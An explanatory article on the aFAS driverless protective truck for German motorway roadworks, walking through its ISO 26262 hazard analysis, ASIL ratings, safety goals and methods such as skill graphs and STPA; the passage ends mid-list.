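# Markus Maurer and the aFAS driverless protective vehicle: the hazard analysis and the road to driverless operation

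## The vehicle, the project and the safety standard

aFAS was a German research project that ran from August 2014 to July 2018 and developed a truck able to follow roadworks along the hard shoulder of a motorway with nobody in the cab. The name abbreviates the German for an automated driverless protective vehicle for motorway roadworks. Eight partners from industry, research and road administration took part. Among them was the Technische Universität (TU) Braunschweig, where Markus Maurer and his colleagues at the Institute of Control Engineering worked on how to make such a vehicle safe enough for public traffic. In 2017 the group published its complete hazard analysis for the truck, a kind of document that companies normally keep confidential.

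### Protective vehicles and their accidents

Crews do much motorway maintenance, such as mowing the verge or sweeping the hard shoulder, while moving slowly for kilometres as traffic passes in the next lane. A second truck, the protective vehicle, follows the working vehicle with a large warning board to alert approaching drivers and shield the crew. A motorist who misses the warning is likely to hit this truck first, which endangers the driver of a conventional protective vehicle.

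Counts of such accidents are rough. Riegelhuth and Schulz (2018), in *aFAS*, a slide presentation from the Hessian road authority Hessen Mobil, give an average of 200 to 250 accidents a year in Germany involving equipment or staff at short-term roadworks (day sites and moving ones). They cite a 2008 report published by the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). Schweiger and Zimmermann, in *Blickrichtungsanalyse und Quantifizierung des Unfallrisikos in Arbeitsstellen kürzerer Dauer*, give the same figure for a narrower group, accidents with warning devices ahead of the roadworks, and take it from a 2004 study. The figure therefore probably predates the 2008 report, and it includes collisions that damaged only equipment.

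The 2008 report by Roos, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Verbesserung der Sicherheit des Betriebspersonals in Arbeitsstellen kürzerer Dauer auf Bundesautobahnen*, is more useful on who gets hurt. It evaluated 951 accident records from 1997 to 2005, supplied by several road administrations. Lorries caused 57% of the accidents. Closures of the hard shoulder accounted for a third of the accidents but half of the 175 maintenance workers injured or killed. Nearly 80% of the worker casualties were inside their vehicle at the time. Moving roadworks made up 28% of all accidents in the sample but 53% of those that hurt someone inside a maintenance vehicle. These counts cover every kind of maintenance vehicle, so they do not show the risk to drivers of protective vehicles separately, but they do support the idea of getting people out of the cab.

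Roos and colleagues also quote a calculation by the road authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, based on accidents in 2001, that maintenance workers were 48 times as likely to have a fatal accident as other employees in trade and industry. An earlier estimate was 12 times. Such ratios are based on very few cases, since only seven workers were killed in the whole sample of 951 accidents.

According to *Arbeitsplatz Straße* (2025), a brochure from the German Road Safety Council (DVR), the federal motorway company and its contractors work at roughly 300,000 short-term roadworks a year. Riegelhuth and Schulz named about 21,000 a year, lasting 125,000 hours in total, as the potential field of use for aFAS, and the older estimates in the 2008 report range from 20,000 to 137,000. The definitions evidently differ, and dividing the accident count by any of these exposure figures would not give a meaningful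 accident rate.

Removing the driver from the truck protects the driver, but not motorists who run into it. In the 2008 sample, the accidents caused 176 casualties among other road users, including 14 deaths.

### Partners, money and aims

In *Automatisch fahrerlos fahrendes Absicherungsfahrzeug für Arbeitsstellen auf Autobahnen (aFAS)*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues trace the idea for the project to an earlier paper by Ohl and colleagues, published in 2012, which compared two ways of automating moving roadworks. Either every vehicle at the site drives itself, or only the protective vehicle does and people still drive the work vehicle. aFAS took up the second, more modest version.

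The truck maker MAN led the consortium, which included the suppliers WABCO, TRW (later part of ZF) and ZF-Lenksysteme, a steering company that became Robert Bosch Automotive Steering during the project. The other members were Hochschule Karlsruhe, TU Braunschweig, BASt and Hessen Mobil, whose staff do this kind of roadwork. The budget was 6.1 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy provided 3.4 million.

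Stolte, Reschka and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Driving*, set out four aims in 2015:

- to develop and build an automated, unmanned protective vehicle for the hard shoulder
- to develop a safety concept for it according to ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and to implement that concept
- to examine the legal side of automated driving and find the limits of the relevant standards, ISO 26262 in particular
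- to operate an unmanned vehicle in public traffic for the first time

Because of its third aim, the project tested the standard as well as the truck. Carmakers had used ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems, but TU Braunschweig noted on its project page that engineers had so far applied it little or not at all to fully automated systems.

Moving roadworks were simple enough to suit a first attempt. The truck stays on the hard shoulder, travels slowly and serves a small group of trained users. Most importantly, it can stop. A sudden standstill is dangerous in a driving lane, but the project's early research found it an acceptable safe state for a protective vehicle on the hard shoulder. The truck must never steer into the right-hand lane by itself, which Stolte and colleagues called probably the most critical failure of the system.

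### A working day and four operating modes

An employee drives the truck from the depot to the site in convoy, at up to 90 km/h, and parks it on the hard shoulder. The employee then moves to the leading vehicle, the manned maintenance vehicle in front that does the mowing or sweeping, and starts the automation from a control panel there. When the work is finished, the crew switches the automation off, and the employee walks back to the truck and drives it to the depot.

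The project's engineers divided this day into four operating modes.

| Mode | Who or what drives | Distance to the leading vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | A human driver | As in normal traffic |
| Safe Halt | The automation brakes the truck and holds it still | Whatever it is when the truck stops |
| Follow Mode | The automation, guided by its own sensors | About 90 m |
| Coupled Mode | The automation, guided mainly by motion data from the leading vehicle | About 10 m |

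Follow Mode is the normal working state. The truck detects the leading vehicle and the lane markings of the hard shoulder and keeps its distance. A gap of 90 m, about half a minute of driving at 10 km/h, leaves room for another vehicle to pull in between. If a broken-down car pulls into the gap, the truck is supposed to detect it and stop.

Coupled Mode is for junctions, where acceleration and deceleration lanes interrupt the hard shoulder and other drivers must cross the path of the roadworks. The crew requests this mode separately, and the truck closes up to the leading vehicle. It ignores the lane markings and follows the motion data that the leading vehicle sends by radio, but still monitors for obstacles ahead. The short gap makes the two vehicles a more compact obstacle and discourages drivers from cutting in between them. The distances changed as the design matured, from the 100 m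 and 5 m discussed in the 2015 paper to the 90 m and 10 m given in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017).

Safe Halt is both the starting point of automated operation and its emergency exit. From Manual Mode the truck can enter it only at a standstill, and the crew then chooses Follow Mode or Coupled Mode from there. During automated driving, any of three conditions sends the truck back into Safe Halt:

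- The operator in the leading vehicle commands it.
- The system reaches a functional boundary, for example because bad weather blinds the sensors, fuel runs low or an obstacle appears.
- The system detects a technical failure in one of its components.

Losing the radio link has the same effect. After a deliberate stop, the operator selects the next mode. After a boundary violation, the operator can try to restart once the cause has gone; otherwise, someone has to drive the truck by hand. The 2015 design had not yet settled the procedure for technical failures.

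Roadworks of this kind move at 10 km/h at most, so the partners limited automated driving to that speed, with a tolerance of 2 km/h, and designed the components for no more than 12 km/h. Much of the safety case depends on this low speed. The specified deceleration in Safe Halt is 4 m/s², which stops a truck travelling at 12 km/h within about 1.4 m and in less than a second once the brakes act.

### Why nobody supervises

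In 2015 almost every automated vehicle on a public road had a person watching over it. TU Braunschweig's Stadtpilot car carried a safety driver in city traffic, as did the car that Daimler and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology drove along the historic Bertha Benz route in 2013. Even in the DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007, an American competition for driverless cars, supervisors could stop the vehicles by remote control. Such a person serves as a fallback, taking over when the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle. aFAS gave up this fallback for two reasons.

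One reason not to use a safety driver is that the project aims to protect the person in the protective vehicle, who is the most exposed to traffic from behind. A safety driver in that seat would run the same risk as before.

The remaining option was supervision from the leading vehicle, where the crew is comparatively safe. Stolte and colleagues relied on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people are poor at passively monitoring a machine that nearly always works. A crew member in the leading vehicle could not guarantee constant attention to the truck behind, so the safety concept could not depend on it. The project adopted this as an assumption and did not set out to test it. The assumption is cautious, because if it is wrong, the truck has one more safeguard than its designers counted on.

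The truck must therefore monitor its own condition. A function called self-perception is designed to compare the state of the components with the limits within which the truck can do its job. It should trigger Safe Halt early, even before an outside observer would see any danger. A safety driver sat in the cab only during the test phase and could override the automation at any time with the steering wheel or pedals.

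These choices determine the truck's level on the scale of driving automation published by the engineering association SAE, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Systems that need a driver's constant supervision reach Level 2 at most. At Level 4, the system steers, brakes, monitors its surroundings and handles its own failures without a human, but only within a limited area of use. The protective vehicle meets this description because it operates without a human only on the hard shoulder and junction lanes, at walking to jogging pace, and stops if something fails. Level 5 has no such limits. Stolte and colleagues explain that to reach Level 5 the truck would also have to drive itself from the depot and back, which a human driver still did.

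### ISO 26262 and its ratings

The project used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which applies to series-produced vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes. The aFAS truck was a prototype and weighed more. The partners applied the standard anyway because they wanted a safety concept that could later serve as the basis for series development, and wanted to find out whether the standard works for a vehicle without a driver.

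The standard deals with *functional safety*, that is, dangers that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. It starts from the *item*, the system or group of systems under examination, which performs a particular function of the vehicle. In aFAS the item was the AFA Logic, the part of the control system specific to automated operation (AFA is the project's abbreviation for the driverless protective vehicle). Steering, brakes, drivetrain and environment perception were outside the item but connected to it, and they could inherit safety requirements from it.

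A *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item. Unintended steering, for example, may hurt nobody on an empty test track but can kill on a motorway, so the engineers combine each hazard with an operational scenario. ISO 26262 calls this combination a hazardous event, but the Braunschweig group found that term ambiguous and used *hazardous scenario* instead.

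In the *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA) the engineers list these scenarios and rate each one on three scales.

| | Severity (S): how bad is the injury? | Exposure (E): how common is the situation? | Controllability (C): can the people involved avert the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never occurs | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simple |
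| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low | Usually possible |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Medium | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | – | High | – |

Exposure measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a given situation, regardless of how often its systems fail. A slope beside moving traffic gets a high rating because the truck meets one on nearly every deployment, however reliable its brakes are. Controllability normally depends on whether the driver or others nearby can act to avoid harm, but when the cab is empty it depends only on the others.

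The three ratings together give the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), which sets how strictly the engineers must develop the functions involved. It runs from A, the least strict, to D. Below A comes QM, for quality management, where ordinary good development practice suffices. The standard prints the assignment as a table, but a simple sum reproduces it. With S from 1 to 3, E from 1 to 4 and C from 1 to 3, there are 36 combinations:

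| S + E + C | Result | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

A scenario with a zero on any scale gets no ASIL, whatever the sum. Two scenarios from the analysis by Stolte and colleagues show how this works. If the steering acts by itself while a human is driving the truck to the site, the result may be a fatal collision (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) that the driver cannot control (C3). The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. If the truck accelerates by itself in convoy, severity and exposure are just as high, but Stolte and colleagues assume that the driver has time to brake (C0). The sum of 7 would give ASIL A, but because of the zero they list the scenario as QM.

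The engineers derive *safety goals* from the rated scenarios. These are the top-level requirements that the rest of the development has to meet. One aFAS goal is "Overrunning hard shoulder markings must be prevented." Each goal takes the ASIL of the scenario it comes from, or the highest ASIL if it comes from several.

Each point a designer takes off the severity, exposure or controllability score lowers the rating by one level until it reaches QM. The exposure score is hard to reduce in aFAS because the truck works beside moving traffic on every deployment, so most of the dangerous scenarios start at E4. The designer therefore has to work mainly on severity and controllability, for example by making the truck move slowly or steer only gently, which gives other drivers more time to react.

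## What the hazard analysis found

The published analysis lists 59 hazardous scenarios. Four are rated ASIL D, one C, 21 B and two A. The other 31 are rated QM, and the engineers marked 14 of those "No Hazard". Of the 21 scenarios at ASIL B, 20 describe much the same accident, in which the truck drifts slowly from the hard shoulder into the right lane and another vehicle hits it. Ten combinations of malfunction and operating mode lead to this accident, so much of the result depends on a few judgements about how well other drivers would cope.

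### From the item to the ratings

Stolte and colleagues began with terminology, because two terms in ISO 26262 were too vague for automated driving. The standard defines an *operational situation* as a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life, but researchers in automated driving distinguish situations from scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, a situation is the information one road user takes from the scene to make a driving decision, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. A hazard analysis must describe events over time from an outside view, so the group used the term *operational scenario* instead.

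The group replaced the term "hazardous event" because "event" can mean an instant or a period. Engineers would normally take it to mean an instant, but the group concluded that the standard uses it for a period. The difference affects the ratings because controllability depends on what other drivers can do in the seconds between the malfunction and the crash.

The analysis itself has six steps:

1. Extract the functions from the item definition, the written description of what the system does and where.
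2. Work out how each function could malfunction.
3. Derive the hazards that follow.
4. Combine the hazards with operational scenarios to get hazardous scenarios.
5. Rate each hazardous scenario to obtain its ASIL.
6. Formulate safety goals.

In Follow Mode, for example, one function is to follow the hard shoulder. The malfunction is that the truck does not follow it, and the hazard is that the truck leaves the shoulder. Scenario 41 combines this hazard with traffic in the right lane. It is rated ASIL B and leads to safety goal SG12, which is that the truck must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder.

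According to Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, the malfunctions the partners considered included broken components, oper ​ators being unsure which mode the truck is in, and sensors working as designed but failing to recognise a lane marking or the leading vehicle.

The partners went through the hazard analysis several times in group meetings, although ISO 26262 presents the process as linear. The numbering in the final table has gaps and letters (10, 10a, 11) because they discarded some scenarios and did not renumber the rest. They revised the analysis in two kinds of loop.

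*Item refinement* changes what the vehicle is meant to do, usually by removing a function. The truck was originally supposed to use the right lane to drive around obstacles on the hard shoulder, but the partners dropped this manoeuvre and kept a general ban on crossing the lane marking. Stolte and colleagues report that the manoeuvre was too demanding for the project's resources. Graubohm and Maurer add that, even with more money, allowing it would have ruled out including such a ban in the safety concept.

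In *safety refinement*, the engineers keep the functions unchanged and specify the hazardous scenarios more precisely until the resulting safety goals are technically achievable.

### The 17 safety goals

The goals fall into three groups by operating mode. The last column gives the highest rating among the scenarios that belong to each goal.

| Goal | Requirement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **All modes** | | |
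| SG01 | No unintended or forbidden change of mode | B |
| SG02 | Intended and permitted changes of mode take place | B |
| SG07 | The operator's display shows the actual mode | A |
| **Manual Mode** | | |
| SG04 | No unintended braking with anti-lock function | C |
| SG05 | No unintended acceleration | QM |
| SG16 | The anti-lock function works | D |
| SG17 | No unintended steering | D |
| **Follow Mode, Coupled Mode, Safe Halt** | | |
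| SG03 | No steering beyond the specified limits | D |
| SG06 | The system detects a driver's intervention | QM |
| SG08 | No unintended slow acceleration | B |
| SG09 | The truck brakes to a standstill | B |
| SG10 | Leaving the tolerance ranges triggers Safe Halt | QM |
| SG11 | The truck stays below its maximum speed | B |
| SG12 | The truck does not cross the hard shoulder markings | B |
| SG13 | The truck detects relevant obstacles and stops | QM |
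| SG14 | The truck identifies the leading vehicle | QM |
| SG15 | The truck detects that the leading vehicle is missing and enters Safe Halt | QM |

Several scenarios are rated QM because the truck can stop. If it brakes by mistake on the hard shoulder, it stays there with its warning board on, and the engineers saw no hazard in that. A mistaken stop on an acceleration or deceleration lane is less clearly safe. Stolte and colleagues rate it S2 and E4 but C0, arguing that drivers leaving the motorway are already braking and that those joining it are usually still at moderate speed. The argument about joining drivers is weak, since they use the acceleration lane to speed up, and C1 would give ASIL A. But the truck was moving at only 10 km/h before it stopped, so the stop changes little for a driver approaching from behind.

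### Steering into the right lane

Scenarios 41 and 41a start with the truck drifting over the marking at about 0.4 m/s. In 41, a convoy of lorries is passing. The first lorry swerves around the truck, but the second, whose view was blocked by the first, brushes against the truck. In 41a, a car runs into the truck even though the truck is plainly visible. Scenarios 35 and 52 describe a much faster departure in Coupled Mode and Follow Mode. The steering turns as far as it can, and the truck follows an arc across all lanes to the guardrail on the far side.

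| Scenario | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41: slow drift, second lorry | S2, vehicles touch slightly | E4, every deployment | C2, view blocked but drivers can normally react | 8 | ASIL B |
| 41a: slow drift, car | S3, large speed difference | E4 | C1, truck easy to see and avoid | 8 | ASIL B |
| 35 and 52: full steering | S3 | E4 | C3, too fast for others to react | 10 | ASIL D |

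In an early version of the analysis, SG12 covered both kinds of departure and had a rating of ASIL D. Every component involved had to meet a high level, from the sensors that detect the lane marking to the control logic and the steering. The partners then split the hazard according to whether the steering stays within its specified range. They assigned ASIL D to SG03, which limits steering, and lowered SG12, which now covered lane keeping, to ASIL B.

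*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the limit as 3° to the left. Motorway bends are gentle enough for the truck to follow within this range. Nolte and colleagues considered a limiter at ASIL D manageable. Comparing a steering angle with a fixed number is far simpler than finding a painted line in changing light and weather. They also point out that the lower rating for lane keeping holds only if the limiter is in place.

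Stolte and colleagues give 0.4 m/s only as an example. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that this is about right at first. Suppose the truck has a wheelbase of 4 m and its front wheels turn by 3°. It follows a circle with a radius of 4 / tan 3°, or about 76 m. If it starts parallel to the lane at 10 km/h, it has moved 1 m sideways after about 4.5 seconds and is drifting at 0.45 m/s. If nothing stops it, the drift reaches about 0.8 m/s by the time it has moved 3.5 m sideways. At full lock, the truck could turn at right angles to the lanes and cross them at its full speed of 2.8 m/s.

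The split depends on the assumption that other drivers can avoid the truck. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, did not assume this in its safety assessment of automated lane centring. It found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, so it assumed C3 for all such vehicles. Under that rule, scenario 41a would be rated ASIL D, and the steering limit would not have lowered the rating for lane keeping. The aFAS assumption is easier to defend for a truck at walking to jogging pace than for a car at motorway speed, because other drivers have several seconds to notice the truck drifting.

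In scenarios 30 and 30a, the truck follows the leading vehicle with a sideways offset and drives partly in the right lane. Stolte and colleagues rate both C0, partly because the warning device is on. This is in some tension with the reason for the project, which is that drivers run into protective vehicles despite the warning board. With a C1 rating, scenario 30a would rise from QM to ASIL B.

The accident record alone does not refute such ratings, because the controllability classes refer to the share of people who can avoid harm. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard's annex requires for C2 that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. A small minority can therefore crash without changing the class. But nobody in the project measured these shares. The consortium investigated a few of the exposure figures, while the severity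 and controllability ratings come entirely from expert judgement.

Lane keeping remained difficult even at ASIL B. According to Riegelhuth and Schulz, the project's greatest technological challenge was detecting when the truck was leaving the hard shoulder at a small steering angle.

### Failures while a person is driving

Two of the four ASIL D ratings and the only ASIL C apply to Manual Mode, in which the automation should do nothing. The control logic still has access to the steering and brakes when an employee drives the truck to the site at up to 90 km/h, so a fault that would cause a slow drift on the hard shoulder can cause a crash at motorway speed.

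Scenario 2 is the unintended steering already described, rated ASIL D. Its C3 rating relies on experience at Bosch Automotive Steering that drivers cannot control a failure that turns the steering fully. In scenarios 3 and 4 the truck brakes by itself. In scenario 3 the anti-lock function works and the truck stays in its lane, but a following vehicle hits it from behind (S2, E4, C3, ASIL C). In scenario 4 the anti-lock function does not work, so the wheels lock, the driver can no longer steer, and the truck leaves its lane (S3, E4, C3, ASIL D). These ratings would apply to any truck whose computer can brake and steer, with or without a driverless mode. The automation therefore imposes strict requirements on the brake and steering systems, even though it is switched off in these scenarios.

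In scenario 1, the system leaves Manual Mode by mistake while the truck is in convoy, and the truck brakes to a standstill. Stolte and colleagues rate this S2, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL B. They give scenario 3 a C3 rating, although they use the same figures for the following driver in both scenarios, with a gap of 35 m, a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s².

The following worked example, which is not part of the published analysis, shows why the two can differ. Both vehicles travel at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s. To stop, the following driver needs

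25 × 1.5 + 25² / (2 × 6) = 37.5 + 52.1 = 89.6 m.

The available room is the gap plus the truck's braking distance. In scenario 1, the truck brakes at 4 m/s², as specified for Safe Halt. The analysis gives no figure for scenario 3, so the example assumes the truck brakes as hard as the vehicle behind it.

| | Truck's braking | Truck's braking distance | Room available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
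| Scenario 1 | 4 m/s² | 78.1 m | 113.1 m | The follower stops with 23.5 m to spare |
| Scenario 3 | 6 m/s² (assumed) | 52.1 m | 87.1 m | The follower is 2.5 m short and hits the truck at about 20 km/h |

In scenario 1, the driver behind could take about 2.4 seconds to react and still stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a gap of 14 m would be just enough. Mainly tailgaters and inattentive drivers are therefore at risk, which fits C2. Stolte and colleagues mention that speeding and tailgating are common on German motorways. In scenario 3, a driver who behaves as assumed still crashes, because a car at 90 km/h covers the 35 m gap in only 1.4 seconds.

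### Obstacle detection

The most debatable rating is the QM for obstacle detection, a rating that requires no more than ordinary development quality. In 2015, two years before the analysis, Stolte and colleagues had written that it was not obvious how the truck could reliably detect every object on the hard shoulder, and that it would probably need at least two redundant sensors.

Scenario 43 describes a car that has made an emergency stop on the hard shoulder, with a person standing between the car and the approaching truck. The truck fails to react. The engineers give these reasons for their ratings:

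- **S2:** the truck is very slow, so they expect severe but not fatal injuries.
- **E2:** obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and a vehicle stopping between the truck and the leading vehicle is rarer still.
- **C1:** the person can easily step aside.

The sum is 5, well within QM. If the people are sitting in the car instead (scenario 43a), they have almost no chance to react, but the engineers rate severity S0 because they expect the passenger cabin to protect them.

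At 10 km/h the truck takes about 11 seconds to cover 30 m, which gives a person time to get out of the way if they notice it and are able to move. But they may be injured, kneeling to change a wheel, or facing away from the truck amid motorway noise. The severity is also open to doubt, because a heavy truck can crush a person against a parked car even at low speed, and may keep pushing if it has not detected the obstacle. Recomputing the scenario with other assumptions gives the following results.

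| Assumption | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM |
| The person cannot step aside | 2 | 2 | 3 | ASIL A |
| The person cannot step aside and may die | 3 | 2 | 3 | ASIL B |
| The same, but such cases are very rare | 3 | 1 | 3 | ASIL A |

ASIL A seems more defensible than the published QM rating for obstacle detection in aFAS. One argument for QM is that controllability refers to people in general, most of whom can walk away from a truck at this speed. If the engineers listed people who cannot move as a separate scenario, exposure might fall as controllability got worse, as in the last row. But the highest-rated scenario sets the level of a safety goal, so one scenario at A would be enough to raise obstacle detection from QM. The control logic had to meet ASIL B anyway because of lane keeping, so the extra work would mainly have affected the obstacle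 sensors.

A later analysis supports this caution. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) applied the aFAS procedure to driverless delivery vans in a depot. They rated the vans' on-board obstacle detection QM as long as the depot restricts people's access to the driving area. With unrestricted access and speeds of 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h), that rating rises to ASIL B, and the rating for detection by the depot's own sensors rises to ASIL C. They did not rate slow vehicles with unrestricted access, the case closest to a hard shoulder. Their QM ratings therefore do not confirm the one in aFAS, where nobody can keep a stranded motorist out of the truck's path.

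### A wrong display and a forbidden situation

In scenarios 37 and 37a, the truck is in Follow Mode but the operator's display shows Safe Halt or Coupled Mode. When the leading vehicle moves off from a standstill, the truck follows after a delay, enters an acceleration or deceleration lane in the wrong mode and may drift into the right lane. Stolte and colleagues rate both scenarios S2, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL A. They admit that before the project began, experts in the consortium had underestimated the work on the operator interface and the control logic.

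Two ratings do not match the reasons given for them. Scenario 37 has the same explanation for controllability as scenario 41, that a truck is hidden behind a lorry, but it is rated C1 instead of C2. Scenario 37a has the same explanation for severity as 41a, a collision with a large speed difference, but it is rated S2 instead of S3. With the usual C2 and S3, both scenarios would have ASIL B, and so would SG07, the goal of displaying the correct mode. The experts may have expected the crew to notice the mistake, but they do not say so.

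Scenarios 46 and 46a concern a truck that follows the hard shoulder without a leading vehicle. The engineers rate exposure E0 (practically never) because the operating instructions forbid this. An instruction is a weak basis for that rating, since people sometimes break rules. NHTSA instead assumed that drivers of partly automated cars might ignore the owner's manual, and separately assessed what happens if they stop paying attention.

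The mistake has little effect here. Both scenarios stay at QM with E1 or E2 and reach ASIL A only at E3, so crews would have to ignore the instruction fairly often before the truck needed stricter development on this point.

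## Whether the method and the standard suit a vehicle without a driver

Although the aFAS truck drives at 10 km/h on one strip of road, its hazard analysis took specialists several rounds of meetings. Stolte and colleagues concluded that conventional hazard analysis has limited suitability for vehicles without human supervision, especially those with a wider range of use. The Braunschweig group tried two methods to support the experts, one that generates scenarios automatically and one that traces the causes of hazards.

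### The case against relying on experts alone

The group's argument has three premises:

1. Experts who list scenarios from experience can miss some.
2. If they miss a scenario, they may build an unsafe system, because no safety goal covers it.
3. A vehicle with a wider range of use meets many more scenarios.

It follows that experts working on such vehicles need methods and tools to support their judgement.

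The project provides good evidence for the first premise. The contributors, whose experience ranged from one year to more than ten, extracted the truck's functions by hand from a description in ordinary language. As they worked, they found functions they had overlooked or defined in contradictory ways. They added SG16, the goal that the anti-lock function works, only in a later round, although it is closely related to a braking goal they already had. SG16 is rated ASIL D, the highest level, so the early drafts lacked one of the strictest requirements in the analysis.

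Repeated review did catch this gap. Stolte and colleagues cite a stopping rule by a researcher named Johansson, under which experts challenge every scenario and treat the list as probably complete once they find no new safety goals. Meeting this rule shows only that these experts have run out of ideas. They may all have overlooked the same thing, and nobody in aFAS had an earlier driverless truck to learn from.

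The second premise needs a qualification, because a missed scenario matters only if it would have led to a new safety goal or a higher rating. For instance, the team could have missed several of the near-identical scenarios about drifting into the right lane without changing the result.

As for the third premise, Stolte and colleagues wrote in 2015 that even the hard shoulder presents too many situations to collect with reasonable effort. Road testing would not fill the gap. They quote an estimate by the automotive engineer Hermann Winner that an automated vehicle would need 100 million kilometres of test drives. Hessen Mobil put the roadworks suitable for aFAS at 125,000 hours a year. At 10 km/h, that comes to at most 1.25 million kilometres a year, so covering Winner's distance would take at least 80 years even if aFAS were used at all of them. His estimate was not meant for slow trucks,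 but it shows why the group looked for missing scenarios through analysis rather than test drives.

### Generating scenarios from a skill graph

ISO 26262 requires engineers to determine hazardous events systematically and suggests brainstorming, checklists, quality records, field studies and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is a study of how each component can fail and what happens then. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2016) explains why none of these methods was suitable. Brainstorming and checklists could not cover the variety of situations, the first vehicle of its type had no quality records or field studies, and a classical FMEA needs a detailed design, which does not exist at the concept stage.

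Their alternative, which they developed during that stage, starts with a *skill graph*. A skill is an activity that the system must perform, described without specifying how it is implemented. The graph begins with the main tasks, such as following the leading vehicle, and links each skill to those it depends on, down to the sensors and actuators. For example, selecting a relevant obstacle depends on perceiving both the object and the edges of the hard shoulder, because the truck has to detect whether the object is in its way.

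The engineers then combine each skill with guide words to find possible malfunctions. They adapted this step from HAZOP, a chemical industry technique in which a team might combine "valve", "flow" and "too much". The original guide words did not suit driving, so the engineers chose their own.

| Kind of skill | Some of the guide words | Example of a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | no, nonexistent, erroneous, too large | The truck does not recognise an object that is there |
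| Planning | conflicting, physically not possible | The planned path contains a turn that the truck cannot make |
| Action | absent, wrong, too large | The truck accelerates too strongly |

A malfunction does harm only in certain surroundings, so the engineers also describe *scenes*, which they deliberately kept coarse. The width of the road, its curvature and the weather are each valid (within the truck's design limits) or invalid (outside them). The hard shoulder is empty or contains a solid object or a vulnerable one, and the truck is standing still or driving at 10 or 80 km/h.

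A database combined the 16 functions and 37 malfunctions with the scenes, producing 5,328 combinations for each operating mode. The paper gives the number of scenes as 145, but 5,328 divided by 37 is 144. The count for scenes at 80 km/h in the automated modes also fits 144, because it is 2,664, or 37 × 72, exactly half of 5,328.

The database then discarded combinations that made no sense, such as overlooking an object on an empty shoulder, and those with functions or speeds that do not occur in the mode. Experts judged the rest by hand.

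| Mode | Combinations | Relevant | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |

The experts assessed 1,462 events and found 750 hazardous. In one, the truck is in Follow Mode at 10 km/h, a person or animal is on the hard shoulder, and the truck fails to treat them as relevant. Many of the 750 lead to the same hazard and rating, because the width of the road, for example, has no effect on a fault in the accelerator. Bagschik and colleagues suggest grouping equivalent scenes, but point out that it is hard to prove such a grouping loses nothing.

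The scenes are coarse because detail can distort the ratings. A specific scene is rarer than a general one, so it gets a lower exposure score and possibly a lower ASIL. Suppose a failure threatens life (S3), other drivers can usually avert the harm (C2), and the failure can happen whenever the truck works beside traffic (E4). The scores add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. An annex to ISO 26262 associates E4 with more than 10% of operating time and E3 with 1% to 10%. If the engineers divide the work into 20 equally common scenes, each takes up 5% of the time and falls to E3. The table then contains 20 entries at ASIL B and none at C, although the truck is as dangerous as before.

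Splitting a scenario is legitimate if the parts differ in severity or controllability, as full steering and a slow drift do in the aFAS analysis. Both parts stayed at exposure class E4.

Even with the skill graph, experts must use their judgement to choose the skills, the guide words and the features of a scene. The database cannot produce a scenario from a feature they left out. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove completeness and know of no way to measure it.

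The hazard analysis also covers only single failures, in line with ISO 26262, and operation outside the truck's limits counts as one. The database therefore excludes a malfunction that happens in weather beyond those limits. This is a serious omission for a vehicle that relies on cameras, since heavy rain can both hide a lane marking and prevent the truck from detecting that its view is impaired. According to the paper, including two or more malfunctions would significantly increase the number of relevant events, and experts would also have to assess them by hand.

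### Tracing causes with STPA

The group's other approach was *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Traditional techniques look for component failures. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes STPA as a way to find a larger set of causes, many of which involve no failure.

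Engineers using STPA model the system as control loops, in which a controller sends a command, an actuator carries it out and sensors report the result. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if the command is missing, is wrong, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough.

Bagschik, Stolte and Maurer (2017), in *Safety Analysis Based on Systems Theory Applied to an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, applied this to the aFAS truck. One requirement is that the truck must never leave the hard shoulder. Another is that it must always keep a defined distance from the boundary. The second requirement is more useful for control because the truck can measure a shrinking distance and correct its course before it crosses the line.

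The command in this loop is the desired steering angle. In the architecture that the group had published in 2015, the loop for Follow Mode works like this:

1. The camera detects the lane marking.
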